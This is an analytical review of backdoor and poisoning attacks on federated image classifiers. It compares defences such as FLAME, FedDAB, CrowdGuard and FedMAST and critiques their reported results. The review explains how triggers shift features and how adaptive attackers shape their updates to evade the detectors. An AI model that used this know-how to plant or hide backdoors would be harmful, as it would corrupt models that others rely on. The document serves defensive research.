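Suppose a model uses two features to tell cats from dogs. Its last layer has the rows $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{dog}} = (0, 1)$ and no biases, so each score equals one feature. An ordinary cat picture has the features (4, 0) and an ordinary dog picture has (0, 4), so the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 in both cases.

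The attacker wants the model to classify cats with a yellow sticker as dogs. They can do this by changing the last layer. If a third feature equals 1 when the sticker is present, a weight of 8 on that feature in the dog row gives "dog" a score of 8, compared with 4 for "cat". The attacker can instead train the feature extractor to output the features (0, 4) for a cat with a sticker. The last layer already classifies those features as a dog, so none of its weights need to change.

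More generally, let $z_s$ and $z_t$ be the scores of the source and target classes without the trigger, and let $\tau$ be the shift that the trigger causes in the features. The target class overtakes the source class if

$$(a_t - a_s)\cdot\tau > z_s - z_t$$

In the example, the right side is 4, and the shift of (−4, 4) makes the left side 8. The attacker can satisfy the inequality by changing either the rows of weights or $\tau$, which depends only on the feature extractor.

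*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the general case, in which a trigger moves inputs into a region of feature space that the classifier assigns to the target class. Other patterns that move inputs there also activate the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that triggers are fundamentally indistinguishable from features already in the data. This is true for the last layer in this example, which receives the same input, (0, 4), for a real dog and for a cat with a sticker.

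As with any learned backdoor, the bias gradient fades once the extractor maps these cats to (0, 4). A detector may still catch the attack while the model is learning the backdoor, because ordinary training changes the last layer as well as the extractor. But an attacker who controls the client's software can send a different last layer from the one ordinary training would produce.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how much a trainable feature helps the attacker. In their small two-class model, a share $\pi$ of one class carries a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and the wrong label. If the model can't adapt its features, the $\alpha$ needed for a given ASR grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ when $\pi$ shrinks. If a feature adapts to the trigger, the required $\alpha$ grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore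 needs a trigger ten times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if one adapts. In both cases, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$.

The calculation assumes that the feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature by gradient descent instead, the overlap was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that a weaker trigger was enough when neural networks learned their features than when the features were frozen. These were single models trained in one place, so the results don't show how a federated attack divides a backdoor between the extractor and the last layer.

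### Where do ordinary backdoors end up?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, investigated this by training a clean model and a backdoored one on MNIST, then combining the feature extractor of each with the classifier of the other. With the backdoored classifier, the ASR was 100% whichever extractor they used. With the clean classifier it was 10%, which probably indicates no backdoor at all, since about a tenth of the test digits belong to the target class. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

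This is weaker evidence that backdoors reside in the last layer than it looks, because the "classifier" in the MNIST network was two of its four layers. The first of those two layers could have learned to respond to the trigger while the final one stayed almost the same. The mixed models kept an accuracy of 98% to 99%. Parts of independently initialised networks wouldn't normally fit together so well, so the two models probably had a common starting point and extractors that had changed little. The experiment shows where one data-poisoning attack left its backdoor, but an attacker might be able to put one elsewhere.

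FL-PLAS, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on this result, has clients share the feature extractor and keep their classifiers to themselves. The server doesn't try to identify attackers, so it doesn't need an honest majority. When 90% of clients were malicious, a visible trigger had an ASR on honest clients' models of 10% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76%, compared with 79% without an attack. In the same tests, LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, stopped working against the visible trigger when more than 20% of clients were malicious on MNIST and more than 40% on CIFAR-10.

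Two other results suggest that the backdoor isn't confined to the classifier. Under an edge-case attack with 90% of clients malicious, FL-PLAS had an ASR of 47%, compared with 84% for plain averaging. Some of that 47% may be ordinary misclassification of unusual aircraft, but there is no figure for a clean model to compare it with. In the other test, Zhang and colleagues varied how many layers of a CIFAR-10 network the clients shared. The ASR was 11% with 10 or 11 shared layers but 37% with 12, even though the classifier was still private.

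In the last row of that comparison, the ASR is zero when clients also share the classifier. This is hard to believe, because plain averaging also shares every layer and had an ASR of 35% with the same fraction of malicious clients.

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had already found that partial sharing can stop backdoors. A method that kept each client's last layer private reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, while methods that shared the whole model gave no protection. But a method that shared the last layer and kept only the normalisation layers private also helped considerably. So if keeping a layer private stops a backdoor, that doesn't prove the backdoor was in that layer, since the layer may only have been necessary for the backdoor to work.

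Qin and colleagues also reset each client's last layer after training and retrained it on the client's own data, which made models much more resistant. This is better evidence that ordinary poisoning depends on the last layer, because the earlier layers did not change. However, they tested a single attacker who could alter only the data and took part in every tenth round. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that a backdoored feature extractor remains a risk when reused with new classification layers. It describes one attack on the extractor, which seemed to work only on a limited set of inputs.

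Keeping the last layer private also means the clients no longer train one complete shared model. The server can't run a last-layer detector either, because it never receives that layer.

### FedSurrogate chooses the layers anew each round

If the backdoor can be in different layers, a server can look for it wherever clients disagree most. Abacha, Teo and colleagues developed a defence of this kind in *FedSurrogate* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, the server calculates the average cosine distance between the updates of every pair of the $N$ clients:

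$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\big)$$

It divides this distance by the median distance across all layers to get the layer's score. If two clients' updates have an average cosine similarity of 0.6 in a typical layer and 0.2 in another, the distances are 0.4 and 0.8, so the second layer scores 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The server then proceeds as follows.

1. It takes the five layers with the highest scores and groups the clients by how similar their updates are in those layers. It provisionally trusts the largest group, which must contain more than half the clients.
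2. It gives every client a second score, based on a fixed set of middle and late layers and averaged over past rounds. Trusted clients with unusually high scores become suspects, and suspects with low scores regain most of their influence.
3. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the suspect's other layers but reduces the client's weight to 0.3.

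With the third step, a false alarm does less harm than it would if suspects were expelled, because a wrongly flagged honest client still contributes something. The first step measures disagreement between clients, so label skew can give the last layer a high score without any attack. The network used on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had only four layers, so choosing five would select all of them unless the software counts weights and biases separately.

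Abacha and colleagues' explanation of the second score also conflicts with their procedure. They write that honest clients score high and attackers low, but their server demotes clients with high scores and rescues those with low ones. The procedure is probably right, because FedGrad uses nearly the same score and also treats high values as suspicious.

The main tests had 20 clients with moderate label skew. Four of the clients were malicious, with a poison rate of 30%. Against three standard backdoor attacks on four image datasets, FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of malicious clients, flagged at most 9.1% of honest ones and kept the ASR below 2.1%. When Abacha and colleagues increased the share of malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 1.6% up to 35%, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

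They also tested three attacks designed to be harder to detect. The first poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. The second, an adaptive attack, makes each layer's update point in nearly the same direction as an honest one. The third, also adaptive, does the same but poisons only a few layers. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary backdoor for comparison.

| Attack | Accuracy | ASR | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
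|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 87.9% | 1.6% | 99.8% | 9.1% |
| Critical layers only | 84.7% | 1.1% | 95.5% | 16.4% |
| Adaptive, honest direction | 87.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Adaptive, honest direction and few layers | 87.6% | 2.5% | 99.8% | 3.1% |

The attack on critical layers did the most damage, although its backdoor failed. It lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and raised the false positive rate to 16.4%, or between two and three of the 16 honest clients in an average round. The abstract's claim of a rate below 10% for all datasets and attack types holds only for the three standard attacks. On CIFAR-100, the same attack also lowered accuracy by about three points, but FedSurrogate flagged only 1.8% of honest clients.

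FedSurrogate caught 99.8% of the clients that restricted their attack to a few layers, so the low ASR may simply mean that the server neutralised nearly all their updates. Abacha and colleagues describe the restriction as an evasion strategy that limits the attack's own effect. Measuring how much the restriction weakens the attack would require the ASR of the same attack without a defence, which the paper doesn't give.

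The attackers supposedly knew the whole defence, but both adaptive attacks, as described, only imitate a clean model that the attacker has trained. Neither directly targets the score that FedSurrogate accumulates over many rounds, which Abacha and colleagues credit for detecting the attacks. The results are encouraging for a defence that isn't tied to one layer, but an attacker who targeted that score directly might do better.

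### Hammer and Anvil assumes a much stronger attacker

Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker the server's rule, all its settings and every honest update of the round before the malicious clients had to reply. Their theory, which they call Hammer and Anvil, classifies attacks by a single number, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{mal}}] \big\rVert$$

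The "anvil" is any defence that filters outliers or limits their influence, so it works best when $\delta$ is large. The "hammer" removes a backdoor after averaging by training the global model further on a small clean dataset. This works best when $\delta$ is small, because a deeply embedded backdoor takes more retraining to remove, which may damage the rest of the model.

If the anvil stops every attack with $\delta$ above 1.0 and the hammer removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 0.6, an attack with $\delta$ between 0.6 and 1.0 can still succeed. If the hammer works up to 1.2, there is no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap.

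The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. For each defence, the attacker looked for a harmful update that the server would accept or couldn't fully undo. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures and keeps the 30% of clients that look most typical. Median of means averages random groups of clients and takes the median of those averages.

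| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it | ASR | Malicious clients needed with fine-tuning added | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% | More than 8 | 27% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | More than 8 | 14% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | More than 8 | 36% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% | 4 | 68% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 85% |

Fine-tuning alone also failed against one malicious client, with an ASR of 87%. Where the table lists "more than 8", the ASR is for eight malicious clients, the largest number tested. The combinations with Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics also worked on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with moderate label skew.

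Saying the defence "held" is generous, because Fenaux and colleagues seem to count a defence as broken only when the ASR reaches 50%, whereas Abacha and colleagues use 5% as a conventional limit. Adding fine-tuning clearly weakened the backdoor, but 36% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. That is mostly a real effect of the adaptive attack, since the Multi-Metrics combination had an ASR of 3% to 4% against ordinary backdoor attacks.

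The best-performing combinations also keep the drawbacks of the methods they combine. Krum and Multi-Metrics both exclude many honest clients, and fine-tuning requires about 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client holds. With eight malicious clients, adding fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 80% to 76% for Krum and from 80% to 75% for FLAME.

The attacker may not have fully adapted to the combined defence. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks they had designed for the filters, arguing that the strongest update that passes the filter is also the best against fine-tuning. That follows only if $\delta$ determines how well a backdoor survives. Two updates of the same size can put a backdoor in different parameters, and Neurotoxin makes backdoors last longer by choosing which parameters to change. Neurotoxin failed against the three best combinations, but an attack designed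 both to pass the filter and to survive fine-tuning would be a harder test.

The researchers also did not run every attack they describe. They claim that their attacks break 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients, but they tested only seven of those defences. One of the other six combines FoolsGold with Krum. They infer that this combination fails, since a single malicious client can beat Krum and FoolsGold is weak against a lone attacker. The inference is plausible but untested, and FoolsGold was the only last-layer method among the 13.

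### How much strength does stealth cost?

Fenaux and colleagues compare their approach to cryptography, where a scheme should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A server that publishes its method, or uses one from the literature, can't rely on secrecy. A defence that stops an attacker who knows everything should also stop one who knows less.

How well FLAME works can depend heavily on the attacker. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, standard attacks from four of 20 clients achieved an ASR below 1% against FLAME. Fenaux and colleagues' adaptive attacker reached 56% with two clients and 98% with eight. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though the two groups didn't use identical settings. Both used 20 clients and the same type of network.

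The strongest attacker may be unrealistic, since encrypted connections would hide the honest updates. A defence that fails against an all-knowing attacker may therefore still be useful, but it should not be called robust in general, and its designers should report how much the attacker has to know before it fails.

Defenders also reply that stealth weakens the attack, a dilemma that DeepSight describes. The Hammer and Anvil results support this in part. The attacker needed four clients to beat Multi-Metrics but only one to beat Krum, and updates mild enough to pass a filter left backdoors that fine-tuning could weaken. However, every defence that relied on one mechanism failed, so the attacker could accept a weaker update unless the server had a second defence that exploited the weakness.

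An attacker may have to give up particularly little to evade a last-layer detector. The theory measures distance over the whole update, but this detector covers only a small part of it. An attacker who keeps the last layer inconspicuous doesn't have to weaken the changes to the feature extractor, unless the server also limits the length of the whole update or examines the other layers. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents a detector that uses statistics from both the classifier and earlier layers.

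Direct evidence is scarce because neither group tested an adaptive attack against a detector that reads mainly the last layer. Abacha and colleagues did test FedGrad against Neurotoxin, which doesn't target FedGrad in particular. On CIFAR-10, FedGrad caught every client that used an ordinary backdoor but only 1% of those that used Neurotoxin. In the Neurotoxin test, it also flagged 98% of the honest clients, and the ASR was 99.9%. This near-complete reversal suggests that FedGrad still separated malicious clients from honest ones but mislabeled the two sets. If so, the fault may lie in the final step, which uses clients' whole models to decide which set is honest, and the last layers may still have carried a usable signal.

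## Do signals from the whole model do better?

Checking the whole update leaves an attacker fewer places to hide a backdoor, but it doesn't necessarily detect more. In the MNIST network described earlier, the last layer has 0.3% of the parameters. Suppose every parameter changes by about the same amount, and a malicious update matches an honest one except that its last layer points the opposite way. The cosine between the two last layers is −1, but between the whole updates it is still 0.99. A server that computes a single cosine over the whole update would miss a difference that is obvious in the last layer. Checking the whole update therefore helps only if the server measures the layers separately or limits the harm from attackers it doesn't detect.

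### FLAME groups, clips and adds noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published FLAME in 2022, and later papers often compare their defences with it. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in their benchmark, the server takes three steps.

1. It computes the cosine between every pair of updates and groups them with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups. It keeps the updates whose directions differ little.
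2. It clips those updates to the median length $M$ and averages them.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with the following standard deviation to every parameter of the new model:

$$\sigma = \lambda M, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The formula for $\lambda$ comes from differential privacy, where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Strict privacy settings would add so much noise that they would ruin the model. With $\varepsilon$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 0.00001, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, and the noise added to a model with 537,610 parameters would be about 3,550 times as long as a typical update. FLAME instead estimates the smallest amount of noise that removes a backdoor.

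### AlignIns and FedDAB also compare signs

An attacker can reverse the signs of a few parameters while barely changing the cosine. AlignIns (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) therefore checks whether updates agree in sign as well as in direction. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar defence, FedDAB, which gives each client two scores.

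The direction score is the average cosine between the client's update and all the others. For the sign score, the server works out the majority sign of each parameter from the current round and the previous three. It then takes the 30% of parameters the client changed most and calculates the share on which the client's recent signs match the majority. The server rejects any client with either score at least one standard deviation from the median, then clips and averages the remaining updates.

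FedDAB also changes how honest clients train. An extra term in the loss pulls a client's features towards those of the global model and away from those of its own previous model. This makes honest updates more alike, so malicious ones should stand out more.

The threshold of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, 32% of honest clients fail a given test, and if the two scores are independent, 53% fail at least one. Malicious clients widen the spread of scores, so fewer honest clients may fail during an attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues evaluate FedDAB by accuracy, ASR and the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly, none of which measures how many honest clients FedDAB rejects.

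In their tests, all 20 clients took part in every round and 30%, 40% or 50% of them were malicious. On CIFAR-10, FedDAB's ASR averaged 3.2% over four backdoor attacks, compared with 4.4% for AlignIns. The contribution of each part was clearest on CIFAR-100 with the stronger of two levels of label skew:

| Checks used, 30% of clients malicious | ASR across the four attacks |
|---|---|
| Direction only | 21–33% |
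| Signs only, largest 30% of parameters | 12–13% |
| Direction and signs, all parameters | 5–9% |
| Direction and signs, largest 50% of parameters | 1.1–1.4% |
| The same, with the extra training term | 0.8–1.1% |

Most of the benefit came from adding the sign check and leaving out parameters that hardly changed. Once the server did both, the extra training term made little difference. With 70% of clients malicious, FedDAB still had an average ASR of only about 14%, which is surprising because the median score should then come from the attackers.

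### CrowdGuard runs every model on clients' data

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) examines what each layer of a model outputs when it processes real data. The server has no data of its own, so CrowdGuard sends every client's model to the other clients for testing. DeepSight instead feeds the models random inputs.

Each client runs all the models on its own examples and records the output of every layer. For each layer, it measures how far a model's output is from the global model's, then divides this distance by the corresponding distance for its own model. It subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, keeping the sign. Suppose that in some layer the distance from the global model is 0.10 for the client's own model, 0.11 for an honest model and 0.16 for a backdoored one. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.6, which become 0.01 and 0.36, so the backdoored model's value is 36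 times the honest model's.

The client averages these values separately for each class and uses principal component analysis to reduce each model to a single number. If statistical tests suggest that the numbers don't form one consistent group, the client splits the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as malicious. It repeats this until the tests show nothing unusual, so it can remove several different backdoors in turn. Malicious clients can vote dishonestly, so the server also clusters the votes, discards the smaller group and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger one.

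Rieger and colleagues include every layer in CrowdGuard because an attacker could otherwise put the backdoor in a layer the defense doesn't check. They raise the same problem with FLARE, which examines the output of only one layer. An attacker who knows how CrowdGuard works can train a model to imitate an honest model's layer outputs, but only on data the attacker has, and the other clients test the model on their own data.

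The main test on CIFAR-10 had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and a poison rate of 10%. CrowdGuard caught all nine and flagged no honest client. It did equally well with other kinds of label skew, poison rates from 10% to 90%, and up to 49% malicious clients. The one exception was the first round of training from a random model. According to the text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the table of results implies that it rejected every one. Rieger and colleagues add that the backdoor had no effect that early and that detection was perfect from the next round on.

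These scores need independent confirmation. Neither the 2025 benchmark nor the comparisons in the FedDAB and FedMAST papers included CrowdGuard.

### FedMAST combines structure and history

FedMAST, which Subramanian, Khan and Islam introduced in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* in September 2026, works entirely on the server. It describes each update by 22 statistics, such as its length, its direction and how the change is divided among the layers. Nine of the 22 involve the last layer. The server expresses each statistic as a distance from the round's median and applies three tests:

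- **Current round:** how far the client's most unusual statistics lie from the median.
- **Pairs:** whether two related statistics are unusual together. If an attacker keeps each of them to a deviation of 2.5, the combined deviation is $\sqrt{2.5^2+2.5^2}$, or about 3.5.
- **History:** how far the statistics lie from those of updates the server accepted earlier.

A client normally becomes a suspect if it fails two of these tests. A separate spectral test looks for small changes that persist over many rounds. It treats the change in a layer's weights as a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how much of the change lies along each of several independent directions. From these it calculates how concentrated the change is:

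$$R = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \rho_j \ln \rho_j, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

Singular values of 6, 2 and 2 give a concentration $R$ of 0.60 and an entropy $H$ of 0.95, while three equal values give 0.33 and 1.10. In each round, a client's score $s$ rises if its change is spread over more directions than other clients' changes. The server then updates a running value for that client:

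$$D \leftarrow 0.7\,D + 0.3\,s$$

A client that scores 0.8 every time keeps a running value of 0.8. If an honest client's scores alternate between +0.8 and −0.8, its running value settles between about −0.14 and +0.14. The server flags clients above the 85th percentile if their value also exceeds 0.5 and they have taken part at least five times. This test uses only layers before the last one.

If the accepted clients as a group differ from those accepted in earlier rounds, the server repeats the selection based on clients' distance from the historical record. In suspicious rounds, it uses the coordinate-wise median instead of averaging and doesn't add the new updates to that record.

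The main tests used CIFAR-10 with mild label skew and sampled ten of 100 clients per round. The attacks included LGA, which aligns each layer of a malicious update with honest updates, and 3DFed, in which malicious clients take different roles and adapt to the defence. The table gives ASR over the last 100 rounds, followed by the false positive rate.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | FLAME | AlignIns | FedMAST |
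|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGA | 3 | 94.7% / 26% | 100.0% / 65% | 1.6% / 24% |
| Distributed backdoor | 4 | 89.5% / 18% | 90.2% / 54% | 0.9% / 4% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 85.3% / 19% | 99.0% / 52% | 1.2% / 10% |

FedMAST also stopped an adaptive attacker who knew its structure but not its thresholds or its record of past updates. The ASR was 1.0% under FedMAST, 26% under FLAME and 99% under AlignIns. Subramanian, Khan and Islam leave two kinds of attacker to future work, one who optimises directly against the running spectral value and one who returns under a new identity to erase it.

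Main-task accuracy under FedMAST was between 94% and 96%, surprisingly high for a network with 0.27 million parameters. In the benchmark, a network about 40 times as large averaged 71% on CIFAR-10 without an attack. The training procedures differed, but the gap is large enough that someone should reproduce the FedMAST results before relying on them.

The false positives also fell disproportionately on a few clients. Across the six main attacks, five honest clients had 69% of their updates rejected, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In a test with stronger skew, the five worst-affected clients had label mixtures similar to other clients', so unusual labels don't explain the pattern. Excluding five clients out of 100 hardly harms the model, but those five then have little influence on it.

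### The comparisons disagree

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is a check by researchers who weren't promoting a defence of their own. The table shows their results on MNIST, averaged over seven targeted attacks and two ways of training.

| Defence | Main evidence and safeguards | ASR, even data | ASR, skewed data | Accuracy, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | 84% | 69% | 89% |
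| FoolsGold | Last layer | 67% | 29% | 44% |
| DeepSight | Last layer and class outputs; clipping | 25% | 47% | 95% |
| FLAME | Whole update; clipping and noise | 9% | 35% | 93% |
| MultiKrum | Whole update | 15% | 50% | 88% |
| FLTrust | Whole update and trusted data; rescaling | 21% | 17% | 91% |

FLAME had a lower ASR than DeepSight in both columns, which is evidence for using the whole update. But with skewed data, DeepSight did slightly better than MultiKrum, which also uses the whole update. FoolsGold's 29% doesn't count as a success because the model had lost half its accuracy. FLTrust did best with skewed data, probably as much because of its trusted examples as because of the layers it uses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when the data are skewed.

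FoolsGold performed much better in the FedDAB tests. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was between 3% and 7% in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and share of malicious clients, slightly above FedDAB's 3% to 4%. In the other, a distributed backdoor with half the clients malicious, its ASR reached 63%. In the CrowdGuard comparison, however, FoolsGold flagged 10 of 11 honest clients, and the model's accuracy fell to 10%.

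The results for AlignIns conflict even more. When it defended against a distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 3% and 7% in the FedDAB tests, with 30% to 50% of clients malicious, but 90% in the FedMAST test, with 40% malicious. Differences in how the honest clients trained may explain part of this gap. All FedDAB clients used the same training settings, whereas each FedMAST client drew its own learning rate and number of passes at random, which makes honest updates less alike. In the FedMAST test, AlignIns rejected more than half the honest clients and accepted 19% of the malicious ones. Designers of rival defences ran both tests, so neither is conclusive about how good AlignIns is.

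### Nobody has isolated the last layer

None of these experiments changes only the layers the server reads. The comparison between DeepSight and FLAME comes closest, because both cluster clients and clip updates to the median length. But they use different clustering rules, DeepSight also runs the models, and FLAME adds noise. FLAME's advantage could come from any of these differences.

FedMAST's ablation tests offer the best clue. Without the spectral record, the server caught 29.6% of malicious LGA updates instead of 99.7%, and the ASR rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. None of the other tests flagged more than 1.8% of those updates on its own, even though nine of the 22 statistics they use involve the last layer. So on this attack, evidence from earlier layers exposed clients that the available last-layer statistics missed.

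However, most of the gain came from keeping the direction of small changes and adding them up over time. A variant that read the same earlier layers, but judged each round separately and ignored whether a change was up or down, caught only 34.6% of the malicious updates. The researchers did not track the direction of changes in the last layer's spectral statistics and add them up over time, so those statistics might also have revealed the attack if treated this way.

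A fair experiment would fix the clustering rule, the clipping bound and the use of past rounds, and give the server one of these inputs at a time:

- the last layer only
- every layer except the last
- the whole update as one vector
- the whole update, with each layer scaled to equal length
- a random selection of parameters, as many as in the last layer

The random selection would show whether the last layer itself matters or any small sample would do. The experimenters would set each threshold in rounds without an attack, so that every version flagged the same share of honest clients, say 5%. They would then compare how many malicious clients each version caught and what ASR remained. They would also test a server that only clips, to measure how much the filter adds.

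The attacks should include label flipping, an ordinary backdoor, and a backdoor in the feature extractor sent with an honest last layer. Repeating the tests at several levels of label skew would show whether earlier layers help distinguish rare honest data from false labels. The public benchmark already has code for FLAME's steps, so the experiment would take fairly little work.

### Testing the new model, or letting several models vote

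A server can also defend the model without deciding which clients are malicious. In BaFFLe (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2021), the server merges all the updates, then asks clients to test the new global model on their own data and look for suspicious changes in its predictions compared with earlier models. If their feedback indicates an attack, the server discards the round.

BaFFLe depends on the last layer's output, and a good backdoor hardly changes that output on ordinary inputs. In a test by Rieger and colleagues, a backdoor trained to stay close to the global model had an attack success rate of 80% against BaFFLe and 0% against CrowdGuard. They ran 30 clean rounds first because BaFFLe needs a history of honest models.

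Discarding rounds also lets an attacker stall the training. If the server draws ten clients from 100 and ten of the 100 are malicious, only about a third of rounds contain no malicious client. A perfect version of this check would discard the other two thirds, including all the honest clients' updates in those rounds.

CARVY-FL, the voting system by Nakada and colleagues, doesn't have to discard any rounds. A backdoor corrupts only one group's vote, whichever layer contains it, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising any signal. However, each model learns from less data. With 100 clients in 20 groups, only five clients train each model, and every prediction requires running 20 models. Larger groups would give better models but fewer votes, so it would take fewer malicious clients to overturn a result. Accuracy would fall most on rare classes, because a group may have no client with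 examples of them.

### Secure aggregation hides the signal

Every detector in this comparison needs to see individual updates, which can reveal private data. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing those updates. In a protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published in 2017, clients add random numbers to their updates, and these numbers cancel out in the sum.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.10, −0.10 and 0.30 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 5, A and C on −3, and B and C on 7.

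| Client | Update | Secret numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +5 − 3 | 2.10 |
| B | −0.10 | −5 + 7 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.30 | +3 − 7 | −3.70 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The server gets the correct total, but the individual values are meaningless. It can't compute the length of a client's update, its cosine similarity with another update, or even the change in a single bias, so neither a last-layer detector nor FLAME can work.

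The sum still contains the malicious client's contribution, but the other clients' updates heavily dilute it. In the earlier ten-class example, a client with a poison rate of 20% had a bias gradient of −0.18 on the target class, about 19 standard deviations from what an honest client with 1,000 balanced examples would send. Averaged with the gradients of 99 such honest clients, it shifts the result by only −0.0018, about 1.9 standard deviations of the average, and label skew would hide a shift that small.

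BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because its clients test only the merged model. Voting could also work with it, since the server needs only the sum for each group. CrowdGuard runs its checks in secure enclaves, areas of a processor that keep their contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Clients and the server can verify which program an enclave is running before they send it a model. This protects the updates without losing any signal, but all the machines need suitable hardware, and CrowdGuard's design assumes that nobody can extract data from the enclaves, although researchers have demonstrated attacks that do.

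### What does the wider search cost?

Comparing every pair among 100 clients requires 4,950 comparisons. These take about 8 billion multiplications for the full MNIST network, which has 1,663,370 parameters, and 25 million for its last layer alone. A modern graphics processor handles either amount in well under a second. Using only the last layer doesn't save any communication, because the server must receive the whole update to average it.

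| Defence | What the checking program must see | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer comparison | Each client's last layer | A few thousand numbers per pair of clients |
| FLAME | Each whole update | All parameters for each pair |
| FedDAB | Each whole update and past signs | The same, and clients run each training input through three models |
| FedMAST | Each whole update and its client's history | 2.7 seconds per round, or 9.1% more running time |
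| CrowdGuard | Each whole model and clients' data, in enclaves | 29.5 seconds per client to check 20 models |
| BaFFLe | The merged model | Clients test one new model |
| Voting | One merged model per group | Several models for each prediction |

CrowdGuard's workload grows fastest as clients are added, because every client checks every model. This takes 400 checks per round with 20 clients and 10,000 with 100. Rieger and colleagues suggest letting only some clients do the checking, but a randomly selected group could have a malicious majority.

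For most of these defences, the best argument for reading only the last layer is privacy. Clients could use secure aggregation for the feature extractor and send the last layer, or just its ten biases, unencrypted. The server could check that part for signs of false labels and leave suspected clients out of the sum, provided the encryption protocol allows clients to drop out. The visible biases would still reveal much about the mix of labels in a client's data, though far less about individual examples than a whole update might.

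An attacker couldn't show the server one set of biases and contribute another, because the server would use the visible ones in the new model. But the attacker could send normal-looking biases and hide a backdoor in the encrypted layers. The server would also need to limit the encrypted part, for example by requiring a cryptographic proof that the client has clipped its update, although clipping alone has often failed on harder images.

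## What changes when only the last layer is trained, or when the model has no class outputs?

When a provider trains a network centrally, freezes the feature extractor and lets clients adapt only the last layer, that layer is the whole update. An attacker then can't hide a backdoor in the feature extractor. Other systems have no last-layer signal. Self-supervised models have no class outputs, and clients that fine-tune a language model often leave its last layer unchanged.

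### When the last layer is the whole update

*Federated Art Chase*, written for a summer school in October 2026, tests training only the last layer. It fine-tunes a small image network, pretrained on photographs, to recognise sketches in ten classes with 97.5% accuracy. It then freezes everything except the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, or 1.3% of the network. Ten clients with label skew train that layer for 50 rounds on sketches chosen because the model did badly on them.

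In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a white 32-pixel pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled those as donuts. The researchers ran each attack with plain averaging and with FLTrust, which weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to an update the server computes on trusted data. The table gives the ASR after 50 rounds.

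| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Label flipping, averaging | Label flipping, FLTrust | Backdoor, averaging | Backdoor, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 21% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| All | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

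Label flipping worked better with three malicious clients than with five. The researchers picked the malicious clients separately for each run, and the three happened to hold most of the circles, the source class, while the five held few. With label skew, the attacker's share of the source-class examples can matter more than the share of clients that are malicious.

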